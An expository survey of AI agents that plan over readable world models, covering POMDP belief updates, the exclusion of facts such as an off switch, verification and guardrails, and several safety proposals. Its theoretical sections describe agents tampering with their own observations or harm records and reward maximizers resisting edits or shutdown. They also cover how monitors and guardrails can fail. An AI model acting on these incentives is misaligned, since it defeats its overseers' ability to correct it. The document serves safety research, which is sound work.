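# AI agents that plan over an explicit, readable world model, and the safety value of knowing what they know

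## How an agent plans over an explicit model of the world

An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. Chess programs, warehouse robots and language models that book flights are all agents. Some agents choose actions using a world model, which predicts what will happen next given the current situation and an action. If designers keep the world model separate from the rest of the agent and write it in terms people understand, they can see what the agent takes to be true of its surroundings, check predictions before the agent acts on them, and correct wrong entries. They can also deliberately leave facts out, such as where the agent's off switch is or what sways the people it talks to. This last use is the most ambitious, and how well it works depends on how the agent's parts fit together.

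A world model alone, such as a weather simulator, has no aims and does not act. To make an agent, designers add a planner, which searches the world model for the actions with the best expected result, and a reward, which is a number that scores each outcome. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, treats the planner and the reward as separate from the world model, though both use its predictions. Reading the whole world model therefore does not reveal what the agent is for, since a robot that delivers medicine and a robot that steals it could use the same floor plan.

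### Three designs

The simplest design is a model-free agent, which has no world model and consists of a policy. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from the agent's task and everything it has observed and done so far to a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the policy until its actions earn a high reward or resemble a demonstrator's. The result is usually a neural network, a very large array of numbers in which no part is labeled as a prediction.

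In another design, the agent has a latent model, a learned world model whose internal variables are numbers with no assigned meaning. One network compresses the camera image or game board into a list of numbers, and a second computes how the list changes after each action. MuZero, a game-playing system from 2020, searches ahead in this way. An engineer can feed in an action and inspect the output, but no single number stands for "the door is locked". Some learned models predict observations directly, such as the next frames of a video, and Zhu treats them as a separate family. A person can look at a predicted frame, but the rules that produced it are in the network's weights, where nobody can simply read them.

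A readable model consists of variables and rules whose meaning a person can state and check. It may be a street map, a table of probabilities, a set of equations or an ordinary computer program (a "code world model"). Chu and colleagues point out that symbolic models state their rules in a form people can inspect and modify, whereas a neural network holds its regularities implicitly, through its architecture and training. Their examples of successful symbolic models include Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations, which are compact world models. Physicists could revise Newton's laws because they could see the assumptions behind them.

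Researchers often call a world model explicit if it is separate from the policy, and by that standard MuZero's model is explicit. An engineer can query a separate model and, in principle, alter it, but can say what they changed only if the model's variables are meaningful.

Agents built around a language model don't fit neatly into any of the three designs. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, observe that such an agent's knowledge is usually scattered across prompts, model weights, text databases, tools and controller code, which makes it hard to inspect and update. They list seven kinds of knowledge that an agent needs and propose an explicit form for each. For example, facts about the world would go into a knowledge graph, the effects of tools into a formal planning language, the agent's own abilities into a registry, and causes and effects into a causal graph.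 They predict that agents rebuilt this way would behave more reliably, but leave this for others to test.

Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea of an inner model to Kenneth Craik, a Scottish psychologist who proposed in 1943 that an organism carrying a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head could try out alternatives and act more safely. Early AI programs applied the idea literally. In the late 1960s, SHRDLU used a hand-built model of a few objects on a table to answer questions such as whether a pyramid can support a block. Such models did not scale to realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them. He argued that "the world is its own best model" because a robot that can look again doesn't need an inner copy, which will only go out of date. Model-free agents that handle many different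 tasks have since supported much of that view.

World models returned with deep learning, because neural networks could learn approximations of their surroundings from experience, without hand-written rules. An early use was driving a virtual race car. When language models began to show abilities that nobody had trained into them, such as playing the board game Othello, several prominent researchers supposed that something like Craik's small-scale model had formed inside. The evidence was mixed. Researchers at Harvard and MIT trained a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan, but its performance collapsed when they blocked 1% of the streets at random. With a consistent street map, it could have found detours. These newer world models were mostly latent, so researchers needed experiments like this one to find out what they contained.

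### Planning when part of the world is hidden

An agent seldom sees everything that matters. A robot's camera does not show what is around the corner, so the robot has to act on probabilities. The standard mathematical description of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Operations researchers developed it, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) connected it to artificial intelligence. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

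The table lists the ingredients, with example values for a delivery robot. The robot must cross a building by corridor A, which may be blocked, or corridor B, which is always open but slower.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the corridor example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The set of states the world might be in | A is clear; A is blocked |
| Act | The set of actions | Sense; take A; take B |
| T(s, a, s′) | The probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ | Sensing leaves the corridor as it was |
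| R(s, a) | The reward for action a in state s | Minus the minutes spent: −2 for A if clear, −12 for A if blocked, −6 for B |
| Ω | The set of possible observations | The readings "blocked" and "clear" |
| O(s′, a, o) | The probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′ | "Blocked" with probability 0.9 if A is blocked, 0.2 if it is clear |
| γ | The discount, a weight between 0 and 1 on later rewards | 1: a later minute counts as much as an early one |

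The agent does not know which state it is in. It keeps a belief state, written b, which gives a probability b(s) to every state it might be in. After an action a and an observation o, the new belief in each state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The formula has two steps. The sum uses the old belief to predict where the action has probably led. Multiplying by O then corrects that prediction by favouring the states that make the actual observation likely. The division makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Both steps matter. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) reports that an earlier version of its algorithm left out the prediction step, and the resulting beliefs were wrong whenever an action could change the world.

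Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with four squares in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look exactly alike. A robot that is equally likely to be on any of those three tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west. It does not see the goal afterwards, so it very probably did not start on the second square. The probability that it is now on the first square falls from one third to 0.10, because an eastward move rarely ends there, and the probabilities for the second and fourth squares rise to 0.45 each.

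A correctly computed belief state is a sufficient statistic, meaning that nothing else in the history of actions and observations would help the agent choose better. If the planner uses only the belief state, an overseer who reads it sees everything from the agent's past that affects its next decision.

To choose, the planner gives each action a value, which is the reward it expects at once plus the discounted value of whatever belief it expects to hold afterwards:

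Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V(b′)

Here b′ is the updated belief after action a and observation o, and V(b′) is the value of the best action available from there. The planner takes the action with the highest Q. Because V includes the same lookahead, the formula compares whole plans. Each plan is a tree that specifies a first action and then the next action for each possible observation at every step. With three actions and two possible observations, there are more than 14 million four-step trees. Most problems of realistic size cannot be solved exactly, so working planners approximate. Even a short, clear world model can therefore produce a plan that its readers did not foresee.

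### The corridor example in full

Corridor A takes 2 minutes if it is clear and 12 if it is blocked. Corridor B takes 6. The world model contains the entry that A is blocked with probability 0.3. If the robot has to choose at once, corridor A costs on average

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 12 = 5.0 minutes

and the planner picks A. It would switch to B if the probability of a blockage rose above 0.4, the point at which A also costs 6 minutes on average.

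Now give the robot the sensor described in the table, and suppose for the moment that using it takes no time. The reading "blocked" can come about in two ways, as a true alarm or a false one:

Pr("blocked") = 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41

True alarms make up 0.27 of that 0.41, so after the reading "blocked" the belief that A is blocked rises from 0.3 to 0.66. It stays below 0.9 because clear corridors are common and some of them set off the sensor. With the new belief, corridor A takes an expected 0.34 × 2 + 0.66 × 12 = 8.6 minutes, so the planner picks B.

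The reading "clear" turns up the other 0.59 of the time. It lowers the belief in a blockage to 0.03 ÷ 0.59, or about 0.05, and corridor A then costs 2.5 minutes. A robot that senses first and follows the better corridor each time needs on average

0.41 × 6 + 0.59 × 2.5 ≈ 3.9 minutes

against 5.0 without the sensor. Sensing is worth a little over a minute, and the planner will choose to sense whenever the reading takes less time than that to obtain. Nobody had to program the robot to gather information. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that the framework draws no line between actions that change the world and actions that inform the agent, since one formula prices both. The price depends entirely on whether the reading could change the decision. If corridor B took 9 minutes instead of 6, the robot would take A even after the reading "blocked", and the same sensor would be worth nothing.

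All of this assumes, as Kaelbling and colleagues state at the outset, that the planner has "a complete and correct model" of how the world behaves. Suppose builders have moved in and corridor A is actually blocked six times in ten. The planner still computes 5.0 minutes and, without a sensor, still picks A, but the robot now averages 8 minutes. The planner has calculated correctly from a wrong entry in its model. If the model is readable, a caretaker who knows about the builders can find that entry and change it.

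Keeping the agent's belief explicit can also improve its decisions, though the evidence from language models is slight. Kaelbling and colleagues use a now-standard test in which an agent stands before two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. The agent earns 10 points for opening the prize door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's. Listening uses 1 point and gives the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. After a single growl, opening the opposite door has an expected value of −6.5, so listening again is better. Over a long run, the best rule is to listen until the agent has heard two more growls from one side than from the other.

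Chattopadhayay and Halder tested the language model GPT-4o on this problem in three setups. In the first, the model saw only the latest observation, and in the second it kept its own notes about the tiger in ordinary prose. In both, it opened a door on the first turn of every episode, picked correctly in 32 of 40, and lost 12 points on average. In the third, a separate program did the Bayesian arithmetic and gave the model exact probabilities. The model then listened 1.45 times on average and picked correctly 95% of the time. These results are weak evidence about current systems, because they come from an older model and 40 episodes of a two-state puzzle. The design of the third setup is more useful than the results, because it keeps the belief outside the language model, where an operator can read it at every step.

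### Four senses of knowing what the agent knows

Knowing what such an agent knows can mean four different things, and a readable model makes some of them far easier to achieve than others.

They may mean that they can read an entry in the agent's model. For example, someone opens a robot's model and finds the number 0.3 next to "A is blocked". This requires a readable model and an accurate label. If the variable actually tracks whether the corridor lights are off, the reader will draw a false conclusion.

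They may mean that they can ask for a prediction, such as by entering "take corridor A" and getting back "5.0 minutes on average". Latent models also allow this if their output is in a form people understand. A prediction can combine many entries, so it can reveal consequences that nobody noticed when reading the entries separately. For example, the 3.9 minutes for sensing first does not appear in the table. But people get predictions only for the questions they think to ask.

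They may mean that they can edit an entry. If they raise the 0.3 to 0.5, the estimated time for corridor A becomes 7 minutes, so a robot without a sensor should now take B. The edit also tests whether the robot's choice depends on the entry. If the robot still takes corridor A, something else evidently determines its choice, and reading the entry explained less than it seemed to.

Finally, they may mean that nothing relevant is stored anywhere else. This is by far the hardest to establish, because someone has to rule out every place and every form in which the fact could be present, whereas finding it once is enough to show that the agent has it. In the corridor model, the designers could delete the variable for blockages and record a flat journey time of 5.0 minutes for corridor A. The planner would then attach no value to sensing, as they wanted. But if the figures of 2 and 12 minutes survive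 in a maintenance file, the deleted blockage probability of 0.3 can be calculated from them and the flat average.

An agent can also hold knowledge in a part where no designer put a model. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent built without a world model that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that detect one chosen concept in a network's internal numbers, to predict for each square of the board whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes predicted this far better from the agent's internal numbers than from the board alone. When drawn as arrows, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent extended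 these routes and sometimes abandoned one that turned out to be infeasible. When the researchers altered the internal numbers to encode a different plan, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly.

So this network contained predictions about the future and used them, although its design included no world model. The study is good evidence that these predictions were present. Its method is much weaker for showing that a network has no such predictions, because the researchers had to guess beforehand which concepts to look for, and a probe for the wrong concept would have found nothing.

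There is a mathematical reason to expect such hidden knowledge in capable agents. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that if an agent can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy alone determines an approximate world model. Their method is to offer the agent a choice of bets. One goal is to try a certain action n times and see a certain result at most k times; the other is to see it more than k times. A competent agent starts on whichever goal is likelier to succeed, and its first move gives the choice away. By raising k until the choice flips, the questioner learns roughly how often the result follows the action. If the true probability is P, the agent handles goals of up to n steps, and its success rate falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction δ, then the estimate is off by no more than

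√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If the probability is 0.3, as it is for the blockage in corridor A, and the agent has a shortfall of one tenth on goals of 101 steps, the error is at most about 0.07. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's architecture, so it also applies to an agent whose readable model has lost an entry. If that agent still does well at a broad range of goals that depend on the missing fact, it has the fact in some other form.

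The result shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate outcome of its next action need not contain a world model. The bound is also loose for rare events. With the same figures, an event that happens once in a thousand tries carries a possible error of about 0.005, five times the probability itself. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem while holding no useful information about something as rare as a person reaching for the off switch.

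The original proof covered only agents that see the whole state of the world and never act at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both restrictions for agents whose shortfall is below one half. Cifuentes points out that, oddly, an agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell, because the goals refer to the true states of the world, even those the agent cannot see. If the goals refer to observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world, and the theorem no longer applies.

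Exclusion means deliberately keeping a fact out of the model the agent plans over, and it depends on this last and hardest kind of knowledge. Designers can read, query and edit the model and find that the fact is gone, but the agent may still get it from a policy network, a stored average or a log file and act on it. If a robot's every decision passes through one small table, designers can come close to certainty by checking that table and the few files around it. If an agent's planner is a language model, they would also have to account for whatever the language model's weights retained from training, which is not listed in any table.

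## What can be checked when the model can be read: the formal case

Exclusion works only if a fact is missing from every part of the agent. Other safety uses of a readable model require the fact to be in the model, in a known place, and correct. Designers can then tie the agent's goal to it, test plans against it, or block actions that it shows to be dangerous. Theorists have worked out what each of these uses would achieve, and under what assumptions. The mathematics is mostly simple, but it is doubtful whether anyone can meet the assumptions.

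### Goals about the world instead of the sensors

A reward-driven agent usually receives its reward as part of its input, along with what its camera and microphones pick up. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau asked what a very capable agent would do if it could change that input. They imagined a "delusion box", which is any mechanism the agent can program to alter its observations before they reach it. For example, a robot has a delusion box if it can tape a photograph over its own camera.

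A reward-maximizing agent will program the box to show the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. It need not even be sure that the box exists. Suppose it believes in the box with probability p, and expects an average reward of r̄ if the box is there and it leaves the box alone. Trying to use the box is worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p), even if the agent would earn a perfect reward in every world without a box. The box therefore wins once

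p > 1 ÷ (2 − r̄)

An agent that earns 0.5 by honest work will switch by the time it is two-thirds sure of the box, while one that earns 0.9 will wait until it is 91% sure. Doing well at the intended task delays the switch, but the threshold stays below certainty for any agent whose honest reward is less than perfect.

Ring and Orseau argue that an agent with a goal defined on its observations will use the box too, as will an agent rewarded for predicting its inputs, which can use the box to make them trivially predictable. Of the four agents they consider, only the knowledge-seeking one avoids relying on the box, because it learns nothing from a signal it wrote itself. They then let the environment change the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reward-maximizing agent behaves exactly like one that aims only to keep its code intact, since the fake reward lasts only as long as the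 program does. So an agent could resist being edited or switched off even if nobody gave it that aim.

Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, proposes to score the modelled state of the world instead of the observations. The agent first looks for the program q that best explains its history, with a penalty for length. This program is its world model. The score for a history h is then

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u₀(h, z)

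Here z is one possible course of events in the model, P(z | h, q) is its probability given everything the agent has seen and done, and u₀ is the score the designers assign to z.

The words "and done" protect the agent from deluding itself. For example, a robot that scores 1 if a parcel is in the ward and 0 if it isn't might tape a photograph of a delivered parcel over its camera. A score computed from the image alone would be 1. Hibbard's score also takes the taping into account, and given the taping, the image is no evidence of where the parcel is. If the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the parcel still being in the storeroom, the robot scores 0.05. The robot also has a reason to keep its camera clear, because seeing where the parcel is helps it choose its next move. Hibbard notes that this reason disappears in a deterministic world, where an agent that has learned the rules can work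 out the state without looking.

To write u₀, the designers must know which internal states of q mean "the parcel is in the ward", but a program found by automatic search has no labels. If they pick a variable that tracks the barcode scanner at the ward door instead, the original problem returns, because the robot can earn its score by waving a barcode at the scanner.

A readable model mostly solves this for parcels and doors, but not for human welfare, where Hibbard relies on conversation. A first agent learns a model of the world that includes people, while separate "surrogate" agents do all the acting. A second agent then asks the simulated version of each person to rate possible futures from 0 to 1, and tries to raise a combined score that gives extra weight to the people who are worst off. Hibbard fixes people's values at the start, since the agent could otherwise raise its score by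 changing what they want. This is ingenious, but the agent still has to find each person in the model, and the simulated people have to answer as the real ones would.

### Checking plans before the agent acts

If a limit on an agent's behaviour refers to variables in its world model, engineers can check a plan against that limit before the agent acts. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want to make such checks as rigorous as the certification of aircraft and nuclear plants. They compare today's AI testing to bridge building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of the bridges built collapsed within the decade. Better theory later brought failures below 0.4% per decade.

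Their design adds a safety specification and a verifier to a world model. The specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world behaves as the model predicts, the verifier either proves that the AI meets the specification or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Without a world model, the verifier could check only the AI's outputs, such as whether a robot ever issues a speed command above some limit, and not their effects, such as whether the robot ever knocks anyone over.

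Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The examples in the right-hand column apply their levels to a delivery robot.

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data | A policy network trained on past deliveries |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network that predicts the robot's next camera images |
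| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models made by humans | A network that proposes maps of the building and gives high probability to the architect's own plan |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-made, that human experts have fully audited | A corridor model whose every entry the caretaker has checked |
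| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law | A model of wheels and brakes that provably covers every movement physics allows |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A proof that the software never issues a speed command above the limit |

An audited readable model is at Level 3. If a language model writes the world model as a program, the result may be at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people check it. Being readable does little to raise the code's level if nobody has read it. The paper puts hand-built models at Level 4 or 5, which seems generous because its examples include epidemic simulators, which are not proved from the laws of physics.

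The verifier's guarantee holds in the real world only to the extent that the model is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues account for this by showing that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, then a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% over a hundred steps and 37% over a thousand. The proof doesn't establish ε, so someone has to estimate it by comparing the model with the world.

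The world may be too complicated to model this well. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world, and that building a world model at least means writing them down, which seems right. They also say that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then accurate models must be possible. This argument is weaker, because the AI's accurate model might be a latent one that nobody can audit, and readable models may have to give up some accuracy or speed. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. They propose listing a range of things a person might do and requiring the plan to be safe for all of them. A robot would then have to be safe whether or not the nurse steps into the corridor. This makes the AI more cautious, and a long enough list will rule out most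 useful plans.

The specification can be as hard to write as the model. A speed limit near people is easy to state, but "never give harmful advice" requires a very detailed world model and a definition of harm, which has many disputed edge cases.

This kind of proof can also conflict with leaving things out of the world model. Under the paper's definition, the world model must cover every effect that matters to the specification. If engineers want proof that a robot will leave its off switch alone, the model they check against has to contain the switch. They could still keep the switch out of the model the robot plans with, as in counterfactual planning, where an agent plans over a deliberately altered model. The guaranteed-safe design does not require the agent and the verifier to share a model, and the agent may be entirely opaque. But then the guarantee comes from the engineers' knowledge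 of the world and does not require them to know what the agent knows.

### Vetoes from an uncertain model

A checker that relies on a single world model inherits that model's mistakes. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) therefore keep many candidate models, which they call theories, and weight each by its prior plausibility and how well it explains the data. They consider a case where several theories fit the evidence equally well and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could go against the correct theory, but the highest estimate of harm from any of the theories can't be lower than the correct one.

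Real theories differ in plausibility, so the method drops those with too little support. It ranks the theories by their current probability and keeps a theory if it holds at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

Pr(harm | true theory) ≤ highest Pr(harm | theory) among the theories kept

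This holds if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability (its weight before any data came in).

Suppose a robot plans to take corridor A and has three theories about who is there: the corridor is empty (probability 0.70, with a 1% risk of knocking someone over), staff are using it (0.25, 5% risk), or a school party is visiting (0.05, 60% risk). A guardrail that blocks anything above 10% would let the robot go if it used the average risk, which is about 5%. Now suppose the three theories started out equally likely and the designers want 90% assurance. Then α must be below 0.033. The school party, at 0.05, stays on the list and sets the bound at 60%, so the guardrail blocks the move.

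Whether that much caution is sensible or excessive depends on the building. Excessive caution becomes a bigger problem with more theories, because the true theory's prior shrinks and α has to shrink with it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if it pays out too much, so that reward and safety conflict. The hidden payout rule was one of 1,024 possibilities. With that many possibilities, 90% assurance requires α to be about 0.0001. When α was very small, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented explosions but earned little. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions, and the machine often exploded. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories.

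Even knowing the true theory didn't help when the risk limit was set too high. A single action with a 10% risk may be allowed, but taking twenty-five of them in a row gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

The bound also requires that the true theory be on the list from the start and that the data contain information about harm. The second requirement raises the delusion box problem in another form. One theory may predict when harm occurs, and another when somebody records harm. As long as the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the two. If the records become inaccurate, the data will favour the theory about records, which is wrong. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently cautious guardrail would keep both theories and could therefore block the first attempt to tamper with the records, provided that the correct theory counts tampering as harm.

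### LawZero's safety case

LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit whose co-president is the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system along these lines called Scientist AI. Its central component, the Predictor, is a network that estimates how likely a statement in ordinary language is to be true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains the motive. Developers train today's assistants to please people, which teaches the assistants to "care" about the effects of their answers and can lead to unintended goals.

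Two design choices are supposed to prevent this in the Predictor. First, its developers enter most text as "someone wrote X", with the source and date, and reserve plain "X" for measurements, proofs and hypotheses. The network then has to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Second, the consequences of an answer never influence the training that produced it. Developers are not even allowed to choose between saved versions of the network based on how their answers turned out in use. Ordinary, auditable code carries out any actions. It uses the Predictor to estimate how much an answer or action would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with doing nothing, and blocks the answer or action if the increase is too large.

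The formal safety case is in Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even behind its guardrail, would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than a set amount. Their central theorem is

Pr(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

We can sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts. Training can multiply that share by at most C. If R were one in a million and C were 100, at most one training run in ten thousand would go wrong.

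The proof takes a few lines, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that it is only algebra once C is assumed to exist. The safety argument depends on R and C being small, and nobody can calculate either directly. They expect C to be small because no training signal points towards dangerous Predictors. They argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

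That number offers little reassurance, because errors in a neural network are seldom independent. The paper says that the theorem doesn't assume they are. One false general belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, could produce all 10,000 errors at once. The paper proposes searching for dangerous Predictors experimentally. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but the search couldn't establish that claim even if it found none.

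The case also requires that the data and the prior have not been rigged. A perfectly honest Predictor behind the guardrail must be safe over a whole deployment, because individually acceptable risks can add up, as the slot machine showed. Withholding an answer must be the safe choice, which it wouldn't be for a fire alarm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The paper also says that the case does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or larger agents built on the Predictor. A robot that consults the Predictor before each move would be one of those larger agents.

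Scientist AI is only partly readable. The Predictor's weights are as opaque as any network's, but a second component, the Explainer, can propose intermediate statements in plain language that people can read. The Predictor assigns each statement a probability, and the final answer is an average over these statements. Dalrymple and colleagues place Bengio's general approach at Level 2, or Level 4 if the model passes additional checks.

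The chain may leave out some of what the model believes. Making sure that a model's answers faithfully reflect its internal beliefs is a well-known problem called eliciting latent knowledge, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say they solve it only in part. Training penalizes explanations whose probabilities don't fit together, which makes a convenient story hard to keep up, but the network could still hold beliefs that never appear in any statement. The same gap makes exclusion hard to verify. The researchers argue that their theorem applies anyway, because hidden beliefs would have to cause coordinated errors before they did harm, so the argument again depends on R.

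### What an observer can learn from conduct

Reading a model takes work that would be unnecessary if watching the agent were enough. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much an observer can infer about an agent's beliefs from its choices and their results. They make the observer's task easier by assuming that the agent always picks what its world model rates best, and that its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the setting where people have observed it. They then ask what it will do in a new setting.

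Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Treatment 0 works for two patients in five and treatment 1 for three in five. Blood pressure also matters, and two patients in five have it at a certain level. The hospital wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at that level. Which treatment will the AI choose for them?

Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that both match every observation. In one, treatment 1 now works for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 0 works for 80% and treatment 1 for 40%. The models agree about the two in five patients whose pressure was already at that level, but differ about the other three in five, whom nobody has seen at that pressure. An AI with the first model will choose treatment 1 and one with the second will choose treatment 0, although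 the two have behaved identically until now.

The general theorem says exactly when an observer can rule a choice out. In a case like this one, where the treatment doesn't affect blood pressure, the condition for ruling out treatment 0 is

(successes with 1 − successes with 0, at that pressure) > share of patients not at that pressure

with the successes counted as shares of all patients. Here the left side is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and the right side is 0.6, so the observer can rule out nothing. The observations allow anything from treatment 0 being better by 0.4 to treatment 1 being better by 0.8. Conduct is informative about a new situation only to the extent that the situation was already common.

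If the agent learns that something about a variable has changed, but not what, no amount of past behaviour lets an observer rule out any choice it might make. Any behaviour is also compatible with the agent believing its decisions are perfectly fair or far from fair, where fair means that a patient from another group would have had the same outcome. An observer can learn more about the agent's beliefs about harm. Suppose a patient is harmed if they would have done better on the alternative, and the chosen treatment works for 60% of patients and the alternative for 70%. An agent with accurate beliefs must then think its choice harms at least 10% of patients and at most 40%.

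These limits are compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues that an agent's policy determines an approximate world model. That theorem applies when the questioner can set the agent a wide range of goals, whereas here the observer watches it pursue one goal in one setting. Bellot and colleagues find that observing the agent in more settings narrows the possibilities. But for a dangerous situation that nobody wants to stage, reading the model may be the only option.

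To tell the two versions of the medical AI apart, the reader needs the causal part of the model, the rule for what happens when something forces the blood pressure to a new value. A readable table of how often each treatment works at each blood pressure would not be enough, because it would be the same for both versions.

### Would reading the world model be enough?

In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, the independent alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis makes the boldest claim for readable models, that people who could read and edit an advanced AI's world model could make the AI safe even if its plans and values stayed opaque. He sees the main obstacle to safety as what he calls the pointers problem. People care about abstract things such as health or honesty, but training rewards whatever a sensor or a human rater registers. Hibbard's formula has the same gap. With a readable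 model, designers could find the variable that represents what people care about and aim the AI at that.

He sees three ways to proceed. Designers could retrain the existing AI towards the variable they have found, discard everything except the world model and train a new policy on it, or write a search procedure by hand and run it over the model. Retraining looks like the weakest choice, because the AI may already have goals of its own that survive the process. One commenter on the essay ranks the options the same way, and plans to build a new policy whose only information about the world comes from a model people understand. That would also suit exclusion, since the new policy would carry over no knowledge from an earlier one.

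Ruthenis gives two reasons to expect that an advanced AI's world model will be readable. One is the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts, such as "tree", because of how the world is structured. The other is that many parts of an AI need to use its world model, so the model should store its contents in a consistent format. Someone who worked out that format could read the whole model. He admits that the evidence from language models is mixed. When researchers edited one to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it wrote about the tower as if it were there, but didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. If it had a unified world model, the edit should have changed its answers about Rome too. Ruthenis suspects this is partly because researchers have missed the unified model and partly because current systems are too weak to need one.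 These explanations may be true, but they are not yet evidence for his view.

By 2025 he had moved from reading an AI's model to building one. His *Research Agenda* proposes compressing a huge, varied dataset into the shortest possible description in a language people can read, such as Python. The shortest description would state each regularity once and build complicated concepts out of simpler ones, as a good codebase does. He argues that it would avoid opaque neural networks because each of their parameters would add to its length. Reading the result would be hard but possible, like learning a vast codebase and a new physics textbook together.

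He divided the work into three problems. The first was to learn a high-level concept from the low-level data it summarizes, such as a cell from its molecules, and he considered the theory well developed. The second was to recognize a familiar concept when it appears in unfamiliar data. He had an idea of how this might work but no formal statement of it. The third was to sort raw data automatically into sets from which a program could learn concepts, and he had only preliminary ideas about how to do this. He nevertheless thought three to five years might be enough.

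Ruthenis answers the objection that good world models are bound to be messy by arguing that people understand their own. They do this by breaking complicated things into parts simple enough to hold in mind. His argument is weaker than he suggests, because people recognize faces and judge tones of voice without being able to say how, and he concedes that some of what we know may be accessible only through intuition. He says he would settle for a model as understandable as our own thoughts, though he expects to do better.

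He answers the objection that symbolic AI has a long record of failure by arguing that it failed as a way of learning. A neural network, or some other process, could do the learning and still produce a symbolic result. That distinction is fair, but his answer about the amount of computation required is less convincing. He points out that translating from one programming language to another adds only a fixed amount to a program's length. But even a short program can take a long time to find, and the search for the shortest description of a large dataset could take too long to be practical. He also notes that human brains build their models with little computation, which is encouraging for world models in general but is weak evidence about ones written in Python.

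The goal problem remains even if all of this succeeds. Commenters on the earlier essay objected that a world model may divide up reality in many ways, with several rough matches for any human concept, and that a variable for "chair" is much easier to imagine than one for "human values". Ruthenis had already written that people may be too confused for their values to correspond to anything definite. He suggested other targets that might be easier to find, such as the process by which people work out their values, a willingness to accept correction, or the faithful interpretation of instructions, but nobody has yet located any of these in a model.

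His fallback is to give the model no goal and study it for discoveries, including ones that would help make other AIs safe. This is the main aim of the 2025 programme. He does not assume that even a model without a goal would be harmless. A model powerful enough to be useful might simulate dangerous agents, and the process that built it might develop its own aims. He lists the difficulty of making the model safe among the reasons he might abandon the programme.

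## How a fact is taken out of the model the agent plans with

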